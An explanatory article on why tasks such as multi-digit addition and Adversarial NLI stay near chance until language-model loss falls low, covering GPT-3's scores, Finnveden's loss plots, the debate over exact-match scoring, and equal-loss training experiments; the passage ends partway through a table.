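# Why some tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic and adversarially written questions, stay near chance until language-model loss is very low

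## The pattern as first seen in GPT-3's eight model sizes

A language model predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of a passage. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside it, often billions of them) until the pieces that actually come next get high probabilities. People also use the model for other tasks, such as answering trivia questions, translating or adding numbers. Scores on most of these tasks rise steadily as models get better at predicting text. On a few, scores stay at the level of guessing while prediction improves a great deal, then rise quickly. The first clear examples were multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling letters and Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a test of logical inference written to defeat language models. They came from measurements OpenAI published in 2020 for GPT-3, a family of eight language models of different sizes.

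Language models read and write text in pieces called tokens. A token is often a short word, a fragment of a longer word or a group of digits. In GPT-3, a token covers about 0.7 of a word on average, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the models. A 700-word page is therefore about 1,000 tokens.

Language-model loss measures how badly a model predicts. For each of the $n$ tokens in a text, take the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to the token that really came next, and average minus the logarithm of these probabilities:

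$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that gives probability 0.5 to one correct token and 0.02 to the next has a loss of (0.69 + 3.91) / 2 = 2.30, the same as a model that gives 0.1 to both. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 11% for the right token, and a loss of 2.0 to about 13.5%. Loss is also called cross-entropy loss or pre-training loss. Developers usually report it on validation text, which they keep out of the training data.

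To test a model on tasks other than prediction, Brown and colleagues mostly used few-shot prompting. They put solved examples into the prompt, added one unsolved problem, and let the model continue the text, with no further training. For arithmetic and ANLI, the prompt held 50 solved examples. They also ran every test one-shot, with a single example, and zero-shot, with only an instruction.

Scores on such tests need a floor to compare them with. Chance level is the score of a model that guesses: 33.3% on a three-way question, 25% on a four-way question. When a model has to write out a number, chance is close to zero. The best fixed guess for the sum of two numbers between 0 and 99 is 99, which is right one time in a hundred, and for numbers up to 99,999 the best fixed guess is right one time in 100,000. The normalised score puts tests with different floors on one scale:

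$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance level}}{\text{maximum} - \text{chance level}}$$

On three-way questions, 40% accuracy gives a chance-adjusted score of (40 − 33.3) / (100 − 33.3), or about 0.10. On four-way questions, it gives 0.20.

### Scores at each size

The eight GPT-3 models range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues trained each one on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia, using the same basic design, so the models differ mainly in size. Their loss fell smoothly as training computation increased, following a power law from which the largest model departed only slightly, if at all. The loss curve gives no indication of where new abilities should begin.

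Ten of the tests were arithmetic: addition and subtraction with two, three, four and five digits, multiplication of two-digit numbers, and a composite test with three one-digit numbers, such as 6 + (4 × 8). The questions were in words ("What is 48 plus 76?"), and the model had to write exactly the right answer. Every model got the same 2,000 random problems per test, so each correct answer added 0.05 percentage points to its score. In ANLI, the model gets a short passage and a claim, and has to decide whether the claim follows from the passage, contradicts it or does neither. For example, if a passage defines melee weapons as those for hand-to-hand combat, the claim that they are also good at long range contradicts it. The questions come in three rounds, each aimed at a newly trained model.

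An appendix of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* lists the scores for every task and model size. The table below shows the few-shot scores, in percent correct, for addition, ANLI and, for contrast, TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

| Parameters | TriviaQA | 2-digit addition | 3-digit addition | 4-digit addition | 5-digit addition | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
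| 125M | 7.0 | 2.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 32.1 | 35.7 | 35.0 |
| 350M | 16.3 | 4.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 32.5 | 33.8 | 34.4 |
| 760M | 26.5 | 3.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 30.9 | 32.1 | 35.1 |
| 1.3B | 32.1 | 4.50 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 32.5 | 31.4 | 36.0 |
| 2.7B | 42.3 | 8.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 33.5 | 32.6 | 32.7 |
| 6.7B | 51.6 | 11.9 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 33.1 | 33.3 | 33.9 |
| 13B | 57.5 | 55.5 | 8.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 33.3 | 32.6 | 34.5 |
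| 175B | 71.2 | 100.0 | 80.4 | 25.5 | 9.30 | 36.8 | 34.0 | 40.2 |

TriviaQA accuracy rises with every increase in model size. Five-digit addition doesn't improve over the first six sizes, then reaches one correct answer out of 2,000 at 13 billion parameters and 186 at 175 billion. The longer the numbers, the larger the model at which the score starts to rise. Two-digit addition is the least flat of the four lengths. Its score rises from 2% to 12% before the sharp increase, so "near chance" describes it only loosely, but the phrase is almost literally true for four and five digits. Subtraction behaves much like addition, and the full-size model scores 98.9% with two digits and 9.9% with five. Scores rise less abruptly on two-digit multiplication, from 1.4% to 7.1% over the first seven sizes and then to 29.2%, and on the composite test, from 1.7% to 10.0% and then to 21.3%.

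The scores depend somewhat on the number of examples in the prompt. On two-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model got 73.0% with one example but 55.5% with 50. The full-size model did better with more examples on nearly every task. On three-digit addition, it scored 34.2% with no examples, 65.5% with one and 80.4% with 50. Under all three kinds of prompt, accuracy still stays flat across the smaller models and rises only in the larger ones.

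The ANLI results are harder to interpret, because guessing already scores a third and the noise is large compared with the gains. Brown and colleagues put the standard deviation at 1.2 points for the 1,500-question set on which they plotted round 3. The full-size model scored 40.2% on that round, which is more than five standard deviations above guessing and almost halfway from guessing to the 48.3% of the best system trained directly on the task. Its 34.0% on round 2 is no better than guessing would explain. Its 36.8% on round 1 is probably above chance, but the 1.3-billion model scored 36.0% on round 3, and there is no reason to think that model could do the task, since the next three sizes up did worse. With one example in the prompt, the full-size model scored 32.0%, 33.9% and 35.1% on the three rounds, all at or close to chance. So the evidence that GPT-3 had left chance on ANLI was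 essentially one score, from the full-size model on round 3 with 50 examples in the prompt.

### Finnveden's plot against loss

The scores above are arranged by parameter count. In a late 2020 LessWrong post, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Lukas Finnveden asked how fast larger models would improve on the tests in the GPT-3 paper. He arranged the scores by loss instead, reading each model's validation loss off the paper's training curves.

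Finnveden preferred to plot performance against loss rather than size because OpenAI trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens. That is far more text than is computationally efficient for the small models, so they perform better than small models normally would, while the largest barely got enough. A trend drawn against size would therefore understate the gains from larger models trained on a suitable amount of text. Loss avoids this problem if it is a good proxy for general ability, meaning that a small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on less should do equally well on other tests whenever they predict text equally well. Finnveden assumed this, and noted that his method would fail if small models trained on a lot of text did systematically better or worse on the tests than their loss implied.

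He then sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories: translation, question answering, common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension, cloze and completion (filling in or ending a passage), Winograd-style questions (finding what a pronoun refers to), the mixed suite SuperGLUE, SAT analogies, ANLI, letter scrambling and arithmetic. He normalised the few-shot scores and averaged them within each category. He acknowledged that the normalisation was rough. He set the maximum about 5% above the human score where one existed, and guessed the maximum for translation.

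Plotted this way, most categories rise along fairly straight lines with similar slopes, and they start and finish at similar heights. Finnveden found this surprising because the tasks are so different, but he attributed part of it to selection, since researchers choose benchmarks that are neither trivial nor hopeless for the models of their day. Scrambling, arithmetic and ANLI were the main outliers, staying flat at high loss and rising only towards the lowest losses. The four smallest models all average under 2% on the ten arithmetic tests. The largest of these, with 1.3 billion parameters, has a loss of 2.2 and is about the size of OpenAI's earlier GPT-2. Researchers who later compared other models at equal loss also reported a threshold near 2.2, above which a task's score stays at chance and below which it rises.

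### What eight finished models can settle

Each point on the plot is a different model at the end of its training, so the plot does not show how any single model's arithmetic changed as its loss fell. It also cannot separate the effect of loss from the effect of size, because every model saw the same amount of text and the larger model always had the lower loss. If arithmetic required a certain number of parameters, regardless of loss, the eight points would look the same. Finnveden's assumption that performance depends on loss may well be right, but the GPT-3 data cannot test it.

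The last jump in accuracy looks so large partly because the two largest models are far apart in size. From 6.7 to 13 billion parameters, about a factor of two, accuracy on two-digit addition rose from 11.9% to 55.5%. The next step, from 13 to 175 billion, is a factor of more than 13, with no model in between. Accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8.4% to 80.4% over that step, and the results don't show whether it rose gradually or within a narrow range of sizes.

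The horizontal axis is logarithmic. Finnveden chose this because loss follows a power law in parameters, data and computation. For computation $C$, the law is $L = a\,C^{-b}$, which gives $\ln L = \ln a - b \ln C$, so equal steps along the axis correspond to equal multiplications of computing power. The logarithmic scale changes the shape of the curve little over the range in question, since the step from 2.2 to 2.0 covers 0.095 and the step from 2.0 to 1.8 covers 0.105. The flat stretch and the rise therefore also appear on an ordinary axis. The logarithmic scale does hide the fact that loss has a floor, because language is partly unpredictable. Finnveden expected the trends in log-loss to bend eventually while test scores kept improving.

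The arithmetic line is the mean of ten tests whose scores start to climb at different model sizes. A plain average of the ten few-shot scores runs 0.6, 1.1, 1.3, 1.7, 2.8, 4.1, 14.3 and 49.6%, a smoother curve than most of the individual tests produce. No single test scores close to the final average, since the full-size model is near perfect on two of the ten and below 10% on two others. Brown and colleagues also published a graph of average accuracy over 42 benchmarks, which rises faster at the largest size. Finnveden pointed out that the arithmetic category has ten benchmarks while the average category has about 4.5, so the late jump in arithmetic pulls up the overall average. When he weighted the categories equally, much of the acceleration disappeared.

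Averaging can just as easily hide a late rise. In RTE, one of the eight tests in SuperGLUE, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, so chance is 50%. Its few-shot scores on the development set lie between 46.9% and 56.3% for the first six model sizes, then reach 60.6% and 72.9% for the last two. ANLI shows the same pattern, with a somewhat later rise. The line for RTE's category on Finnveden's plot rises without any such break.

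The losses on the plot were all measured on one validation set with one tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, so a loss measured elsewhere belongs on a different axis. This came up in the comments under Finnveden's follow-up, *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), when readers wanted to add DeepMind's model Chinchilla. The curve its developers had fitted implied that loss would never go below 1.69, which Finnveden could not reconcile with a familiar estimate of 0.7 for ideal prediction. A commenter replied that the first number was per token and the second per character. In the commenter's worked example, Chinchilla's loss on one set of Wikipedia text was 1.97 nats per token, or about 0.67 bits per character if a token averages 4.3 characters. With a tokeniser whose tokens averaged three characters, a model that predicted the same text equally well would have a loss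 of about 1.4 nats per token. Losses also differ between corpora because some texts are easier to predict. A threshold of 2.2 in one study can therefore be compared directly with a threshold in another only if both used the same text and the same tokeniser.

### Two explanations, and how far they go

Among his outliers, Finnveden took arithmetic and scrambling to be narrow tasks that are easy once a model learns the trick, so scores stay flat until then and rise quickly afterwards. He assumed that ANLI scores were poor because of the benchmark's adversarial procedure. Many benchmarks leave out questions that some tested model could already answer, he wrote, but ANLI does so to an unusual degree. He added that he would not have predicted such poor scores beforehand.

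The GPT-3 paper gives some support for the first idea. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test, in two common written forms, and found 17 of them. For subtraction they found 2. The largest model was therefore not looking up sums it had seen written that way. Its wrong answers also often looked like calculation errors, such as a missing carry.

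Someone who has learnt to carry can add numbers of any length, but the full-size model scored 100% on two-digit addition, 80.4% on three-digit, 25.5% on four-digit and 9.3% on five-digit. The model may have learnt several partial tricks, each good for numbers of a certain length. Or it may have learnt one general method but made occasional errors, which lower scores more on longer sums because exact-match scoring gives credit only when every digit is right. The scores across model sizes fit both explanations. On the scrambling tests, Finnveden saw no improvement at all at first and then a fast one, whereas Brown and colleagues, looking at the same tests one by one, described the growth as generally smooth and singled out only the task of removing inserted symbols as turning upward.

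The adversarial procedure alone does not easily explain the ANLI results, because most of the models were also at chance on RTE, which the GPT-3 paper does not describe as adversarial. Brown and colleagues suspected the format, since GPT-3 seemed weak at tasks that require comparing two sentences or snippets. Even the full-size model was at chance on WiC, another SuperGLUE test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It scored 49.4% on this two-way question after the researchers had tried several phrasings. ANLI combines this format with questions that people selected for difficulty. The models rose above chance at a larger size on ANLI than on RTE, which fits the idea that selection adds to the difficulty, but the two tests differ in too many other ways for eight data points to separate the effects of format and selection.

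Finnveden's view of the curves also suggests a simpler explanation for the flat stretch. He expected every test to follow an S-shaped curve in the long run, starting at guessing, then growing roughly exponentially, then slowly approaching the maximum. On this view, the outliers are ordinary tests at an early stage, which translation and question answering had passed through at smaller sizes. Exponential growth from a tiny base is hard to see on a plot that runs from 0 to 1. Three-digit addition rose sixfold between the smallest model and the sixth, but only from 0.15% to 0.90%. On a three-way question, a gain of less than a point is lost in the noise around 33%, so some models that scored 33% on ANLI may already have been slightly better than guessing.

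### Extrapolations, and what PaLM added

Finnveden fitted a straight line and a sigmoid (an S-curve from 0 to 100% with its midpoint at 50%) to each category. He suspected that the lines would be too optimistic above about 90% and thought the sigmoids were more likely to underestimate progress. Scrambling and arithmetic clearly did not follow straight lines, so he fitted only sigmoids to them. He did not extrapolate ANLI at all, which is understandable given its scores. Averaged over the three rounds, the 13-billion model scores 33.5% and the full-size model 37.0%, a normalised score of about 0.05 if the maximum is 100%. Fitting a sigmoid means estimating both its steepness and its midpoint, and a single point barely above chance cannot determine both. Finnveden had warned that even with more data, it is hard to locate the turning point of an S-curve until there are plenty of points beyond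 it.

From the other categories, he concluded that near-maximum scores would take at least three orders of magnitude more computing power, at a cost of around $1 billion in 2020 prices, and more likely than not no more than five to six. On most tests GPT-3 was in line with the trend from the smaller models, and the sudden gains were confined to tasks he regarded as narrow. He therefore thought scaling alone was less likely to bring big surprises, as long as most of the value of AI comes from broad ability. He wrote that scaling might still surprise people if important future tasks turned out to be as narrow as arithmetic.

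The first check came in April 2022, when Google published results for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. Finnveden added its scores to the old graph, with the sigmoids still fitted only to GPT-3. ANLI improved impressively, but he did not find this too surprising because its curve had just started to rise. SuperGLUE was above its trend, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension were on theirs, and question answering, Winograd and cloze tasks were below. He did not mention arithmetic or scrambling in his remarks on the new scores. He found the result a little disappointing overall, since two years of better methods should have put PaLM above a trend from 2020.

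For ANLI, this establishes that the score at 175 billion parameters was the beginning of a real rise. It is much weaker evidence about the loss at which the rise begins. Google had not reported a loss for PaLM, let alone one on GPT-3's validation text, so Finnveden inferred PaLM's position on the axis from its size and training data, using the scaling laws OpenAI had published in 2020. By then the Chinchilla work had shown that those laws led to an inefficient balance between model size and data. GPT-3 had also done slightly worse than the laws predicted, so its points were further to the left than expected from its training compute, and the distance to PaLM looked larger than it was.

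Finnveden returned to the subject in 2023 and collected the posts in a series under the original title. This time he rebuilt the axis around the Chinchilla formula for reducible loss, the part of the loss above the floor that language itself sets:

$$L_{\text{reducible}} = 406.4\,N^{-0.34} + 410.7\,D^{-0.28}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For PaLM the two terms are about 0.04 and 0.19, so most of the remaining reducible loss was due to limited data. The formula assumes that a model makes good use of its training data, and Finnveden doubted that GPT-3's small models had done so with their 300 billion tokens. He therefore used the older scaling laws to work out what model size and amount of data would give their measured loss, and then put those numbers into the new formula.

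He then added Google's PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4. For PaLM-2 he relied on a press leak that gave 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, and he had to switch to one-shot scores because Google had published nothing else. With one example, GPT-3 had scored at or near chance on all three rounds of ANLI, so the one-shot curve showed even less of a trend to extrapolate. His verdicts on the categories were about the same as for PaLM a year earlier, including gains on ANLI, though he said this might be because the fitted lines still rested mostly on GPT-3's points. GPT-4's report included only four of his benchmarks, none of them outliers. GPT-4 beat the trend on a grade-school science test, matched it on HellaSwag, and fell short of it on WinoGrande and DROP.

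## Adding numbers when only a fully correct answer counts

OpenAI scored GPT-3's arithmetic tests by exact match, so a sum with one wrong digit counted the same as no answer. Under this rule, a model can get steadily better at producing single digits while its score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about how much the scoring rule, rather than a real change in the models, explains the reported jumps in scores.

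### From single digits to whole answers

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the tokens before it. The probability of the whole answer is therefore a product. For an answer with digits $d_1, \dots, d_n$, one token per digit,

$$P(\text{answer}) = P(d_1)\,P(d_2 \mid d_1)\cdots P(d_n \mid d_1,\dots,d_{n-1})$$

where every factor also depends on the question. This is exact and doesn't require the digits to be independent. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject, puts the same factorisation at the heart of next-token prediction. If the digits are independent, and each is right with the same probability $p$, every factor equals $p$ and

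$$P(\text{answer}) = p^n$$

When a token covers several digits, $n$ counts tokens instead. The table applies the formula to a five-digit answer and also lists the average number of wrong digits, $n(1-p)$.

| Probability that a digit is right | Wrong digits per answer | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 95% |

For a five-digit answer, raising per-digit accuracy $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8 removes 1.5 errors on average and adds 30 points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.99 removes slightly less than one error and adds 62 points. The slope of the exact-match score for an $n$-digit answer is $np^{n-1}$, so with five digits, one more percentage point of digit accuracy adds about 0.3 points at $p = 0.5$ and 3.3 points at $p = 0.9$.

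If $\ell$ is the loss per digit, then $p = e^{-\ell}$ and the score is $e^{-n\ell}$. Suppose that $\ell$ halves each time developers make the model ten times larger, from 1.6 to 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The five-digit scores are then 0.03%, 1.8%, 13.5%, 37% and 61%. The scores rise without a sudden jump, but the first two are close to zero on a graph with a linear scale. On a test of 2,000 problems, the size OpenAI used, a model with a true accuracy of 0.03% would get no answers right about half the time.

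The example and the explanation from scoring both assume that the loss on the digits falls steadily. Language-model loss does fall steadily, but it averages over ordinary text, in which sums are rare, so the loss on the digits may not fall as steadily.

### Rescoring GPT-3's answers

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this arithmetic to explain the published jumps. They challenged the idea of emergent abilities, which Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, had defined as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and that therefore can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that the error rate per token falls smoothly, and that this improvement looks like a jump when researchers choose a measure that distorts it,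 use too few test problems to detect very low scores, or test too few large models.

To check this on arithmetic, they tested the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered through its API in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. The researchers scored the same outputs by exact match and by token edit distance, the number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one.

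Exact-match accuracy on the longest answers (target lengths of four and five) stayed flat as models grew, then jumped late. Edit distance on the same outputs improved gradually with model size. As the formula predicts, exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the target got longer, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to target length. The researchers then generated more test problems to check whether the small models' accuracy was really zero. All four models scored above chance on both tasks, and the scores rose steadily on a logarithmic accuracy axis. The researchers did not report how many problems they used in either round of testing, so it's hard to say how precise the smallest scores are.

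Schaeffer and colleagues also studied BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the jumps that earlier researchers had marked there by hand appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. For Google's LaMDA models, jumps under this measure disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probability for an answer and the truth. They could also produce apparent jumps by changing the measure. A network's accuracy at classifying images of handwritten characters rose gradually with size, but the skill seemed to appear suddenly when they gave credit only for several correct images in a row.

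The image experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it seems if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two measures anyway. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the field, objects to another part of the analysis, which counted a jump only if the range of scores was more than 100 times the typical step between neighbouring models. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the range is 85 points and the typical step is 10, so the ratio is only 8.5 and the leap from 20% to 90% doesn't count.

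Schaeffer and colleagues softened their conclusion during 2023. Their May preprint described metric choice as "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". Their NeurIPS conference version later that year described it as "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities", and they accepted that other abilities might genuinely appear abruptly.

### What partial credit rewards

Carries link the digits of a sum, so the digits are not independent. For example, 4,998 + 5,001 is 9,999, but 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000, so one extra unit in the last column changes every digit of the answer. A model gets several digits right or wrong together, depending on whether it handles such a carry. When errors cluster like this, whole answers are right more often than $p^n$. If five digits are all right half the time and all wrong the other half, the exact-match score is 50%, compared with 3% if the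 digits were independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, but kept it because the resulting curves resembled the published ones.

Partial credit also goes to answers that involve little or no adding. On random pairs of four-digit numbers, a program that adds each column separately and ignores every carry gets about 64% of the last four digits right, and about 7% of the whole answers. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4,237 + 5,487 = 9,724. If each digit is a token, the answer 2,724 is one edit from correct, yet it is off by 7,000. Edit distance also falls when a model merely learns to stop after the right number of digits, since every extra token counts as an error. Schaeffer and colleagues left this effect out of their formulas because they couldn't model how often a language model writes too much or too little.

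Some small models get many answer tokens right but almost no whole answers. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) trained small transformers on two-digit addition and tested them on the same sums in a three-digit layout (OOD means "out of distribution"). The standard version got 20% of the answer tokens right but only 0.08% of the whole answers. Another version, which encoded digit positions differently, got 36% of the tokens and essentially no whole answers in five training runs. If its errors had been independent, it would have got between 1% and 5% of three- or four-digit answers right. A version that had seen the three-digit layout in training got 85% of tokens and 44% of whole answers, but still failed on practically all genuine three-digit sums. A rising token score can therefore mean that a model has learned what answers look like, not how to add.

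Exact match is the natural measure for people who need to use the answer. Someone adding up a bill can't do much with a total that has a wrong digit in an unknown place. If a model's digit accuracy rises steadily from 0.8 to 0.99, it goes from getting two in three five-digit answers wrong to getting 19 in 20 right, which makes it more useful whatever the shape of the underlying curve. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the best measure depends on what people want, and knew of no study of whether human judgement has thresholds of its own. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) shifts the debate from whether a measure is continuous to what it shows about mastery of the task.

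Some jumps also appear under measures less strict than exact match. According to Berti and colleagues, Wei and colleagues had already found sudden jumps on some BIG-Bench tasks even with partial credit, including one on the periodic table and one on phonetic transliteration. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) also reports a threshold under continuous measures on the multiple-choice exams MMLU and C-Eval. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) measures addition with the loss on the worst token of each answer instead of exact match. This is a good continuous counterpart because, like exact match, it depends on the worst digit, but it has no cut-off. On sums longer than those in training, the runs still fell into a successful group and a failing one, so the cut-off alone had not caused the split.

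### Smooth afterwards, predictable beforehand

Wei and colleagues define emergent abilities by their suddenness and unpredictability, and a smoother curve addresses only the suddenness. Predicting a jump with $p^n$ requires knowing $p$ for a model that doesn't exist yet.

The four GPT-3 models are weak evidence here. None has between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap, and a line between two points looks smooth under any measure. Berti and colleagues add that the logarithmic axis hides the remaining jump, since accuracy on the longer answers still goes from under 10% to nearly 100% by the largest model. That criticism seems only half right, because $p^n$ predicts a steep final stretch, but it's fair to say that the stretch is still there. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) fills in the gaps with many public models. On three-digit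 subtraction and two-digit multiplication, both on Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities, the scores follow smooth S-shaped curves. Part of the suddenness in the earlier graphs therefore came from plotting so few models.

Whether token probabilities can forecast whole-answer scores was the subject of Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They used Pythia, a public family of eight models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with eight checkpoints of each. The models solved 128 problems from GSM8K (school-level word problems) and 128 from MATH (competition problems). For each checkpoint the researchers computed $q$, the average probability it gives to the reference solution in the benchmark, and fitted the pass rate as

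$$-\ln(\text{pass rate}) = \xi + K\,(-\ln q)^{\kappa}$$

The simple formula is the special case $\xi = 0$ and $K = \kappa = 1$, where the reference is the only acceptable answer and the pass rate equals $q$. A word problem has many valid solutions, so the three constants have to come from data.

On GSM8K, the fitted constants stayed near their final values even when the fit used only models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the largest one. On MATH, the exponent $\kappa$ was stable over only about a 100-fold range of training compute. The forecasts for the largest model were no better overall than those from training compute alone. They were slightly better when the model had few attempts per problem and slightly worse when it had many. The formula also takes the target model's own $q$ as an input, so forecasting an untrained model's performance would require forecasting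 $q$ as well.

The compute-based law in the same study can fail outside the range it was fitted to. For a single attempt at GSM8K, it has a floor of about 2 on $-\ln(\text{pass rate})$, which caps accuracy at roughly 13.5% however much compute developers add. Berti and colleagues list 96.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though that model differs from Pythia in much more than compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) instead fits the same logarithm of accuracy to model size and data without a floor. It assumes that unlimited compute would bring perfect accuracy, and allows for mislabelled questions only in an extension.

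Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They reasoned that early checkpoints and small models can all score the same on a hard test, which leaves no trend to extrapolate, but that a model that cannot yet solve a problem may already give high probability to the crucial steps of a solution. They ran models over expert solutions and computed 80 statistics of the next-token probabilities, such as how often the expert's token was the model's first choice, with extra weight on rare tokens. These statistics follow smooth power laws during training. Extrapolating them and converting the result to accuracy roughly halved the forecast error across an 18-fold range of compute.

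In a separate test, Patel and colleagues ranked 18 models on six hard reasoning benchmarks. A combination of the statistics reached a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order, against 0.36 for plain loss on web text. A weighted loss on expert solutions reached only 0.33, so token probabilities on the right text weren't enough on their own. The researchers needed known accuracies on other benchmarks to learn which statistics to trust, and they didn't test long addition, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the GPT-3 jump.

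Results across many tasks are more discouraging. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) concludes that, more often than not, a task has no predictable scaling law, even when the training and validation text are held fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, and adds that well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity but don't remove it.

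### The GPT-3 addition scores, digit by digit

The published GPT-3 scores allow a rough check. If a two-digit sum is right with probability $p^2$ and a three-digit sum with probability $p^3$, the per-digit accuracy $p$ is the square root of the first score and the cube root of the second. The table shows the results for few-shot addition. About half the sums have one more digit than this assumes, and accounting for it would raise most of the values somewhat without changing the pattern.

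| Parameters | Implied digit accuracy, 2-digit addition | Implied digit accuracy, 3-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 350M | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 760M | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 1.3B | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 2.7B | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 6.7B | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 13B | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| 175B | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The scoring rule explains much of the pattern. On three-digit sums, the implied digit accuracy nearly doubles across the first six models, from 0.11 to 0.21, while the raw score rises by less than a percentage point. The rule also explains why scores on longer sums should start to rise sharply at larger model sizes. Even if the digits of a long sum were no harder than those of a short one, the 13-billion-parameter model's digit accuracy of 0.44 would give a score below 2% on five-digit answers.

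Digit accuracy still rises abruptly, however. On three-digit sums it doubled as models grew fifty-fold to 6.7 billion parameters, then doubled again by 13 billion. Loss per digit fell from 2.17 to 1.57 across the first six models, then to 0.83 and 0.07 in the last two. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used a power law only as an illustration, but one drawn through the first and sixth models predicts about 3% on three-digit addition for the full-size model, which scored 80.4%. The smallest model's score rests on three correct answers out of 2,000, but noise of that size is far too small to explain the gap. Someone who knew the formula in 2020 and had only the six smallest models would still not have predicted the jump.

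The formula also fails if digit accuracy is assumed to be the same for sums of every length. For the full-size model, the implied digit accuracy is 0.93 on three-digit sums, 0.71 on four-digit sums and 0.62 on five-digit sums. If it had stayed at 0.93, the model would have scored about 75% and 70% on the two longer tests instead of 25.5% and 9.3%. Clustered errors make these values approximate, but a drop this large suggests that the model was less accurate per digit on longer sums. Longer chains of carries or the scarcity of long sums in the training text could cause that.

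## More than thirty models trained from scratch, compared at equal loss

OpenAI trained all eight GPT-3 models on the same amount of text, so their scores cannot show whether loss or size determines when a model scores above chance. Separating the two requires models of different sizes that reach the same loss, such as a small model trained on a lot of text and a larger one trained on less. Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang trained more than 30 such models for *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, the most direct test of the idea that some tasks have a loss threshold.

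Two models with the same average loss could still score differently on exam questions, because the average includes some documents that are much easier to predict than others. A test prompt may also be unlike anything in the training text, and how well a model performs on unfamiliar prompts can depend on its size.

### Three long training runs and 28 short ones

Du and colleagues used the same text, the same tokeniser and essentially the same architecture for every model. The text was four parts English to one part Chinese, drawn from web pages, books, Wikipedia, research papers and code. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They measured loss on the training text, but the models saw more than 90% of the documents only once, so this is close to the loss on new text.

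Developers make large adjustments to a model's parameters early in training and small ones towards the end, so a checkpoint saved halfway, unlike a finished model, has never had the small ones. The researchers therefore also trained 28 smaller models to completion, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. They planned each model's schedule of adjustments for the amount of text it was trained on.

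The models took six kinds of test, each in English and Chinese. The table lists the tests with two correlations between score and loss across the checkpoints of the three large models. The Pearson correlation is close to −1 when the points lie near a downward-sloping straight line. The Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the points, so it is close to −1 whenever lower loss consistently goes with a higher score, even if the curve bends.

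| Task | English / Chinese test | Pearson | Spearman | Score as loss falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | TriviaQA / NLPCC-KBQA | −0.994 / −0.982 | −0.996 / −0.984 | rises from the start |
| Choosing what happens next | HellaSwag / ClozeT | −0.994 / −0.985 | −0.996 / −0.986 | rises from the start |
| Reading comprehension | RACE / C3 | −0.963 / −0.993 | −0.977 / −0.988 | rises from the start |
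| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande / CLUEWSC | −0.988 / −0.972 | −0.978 / −0.947 | rises from the start |
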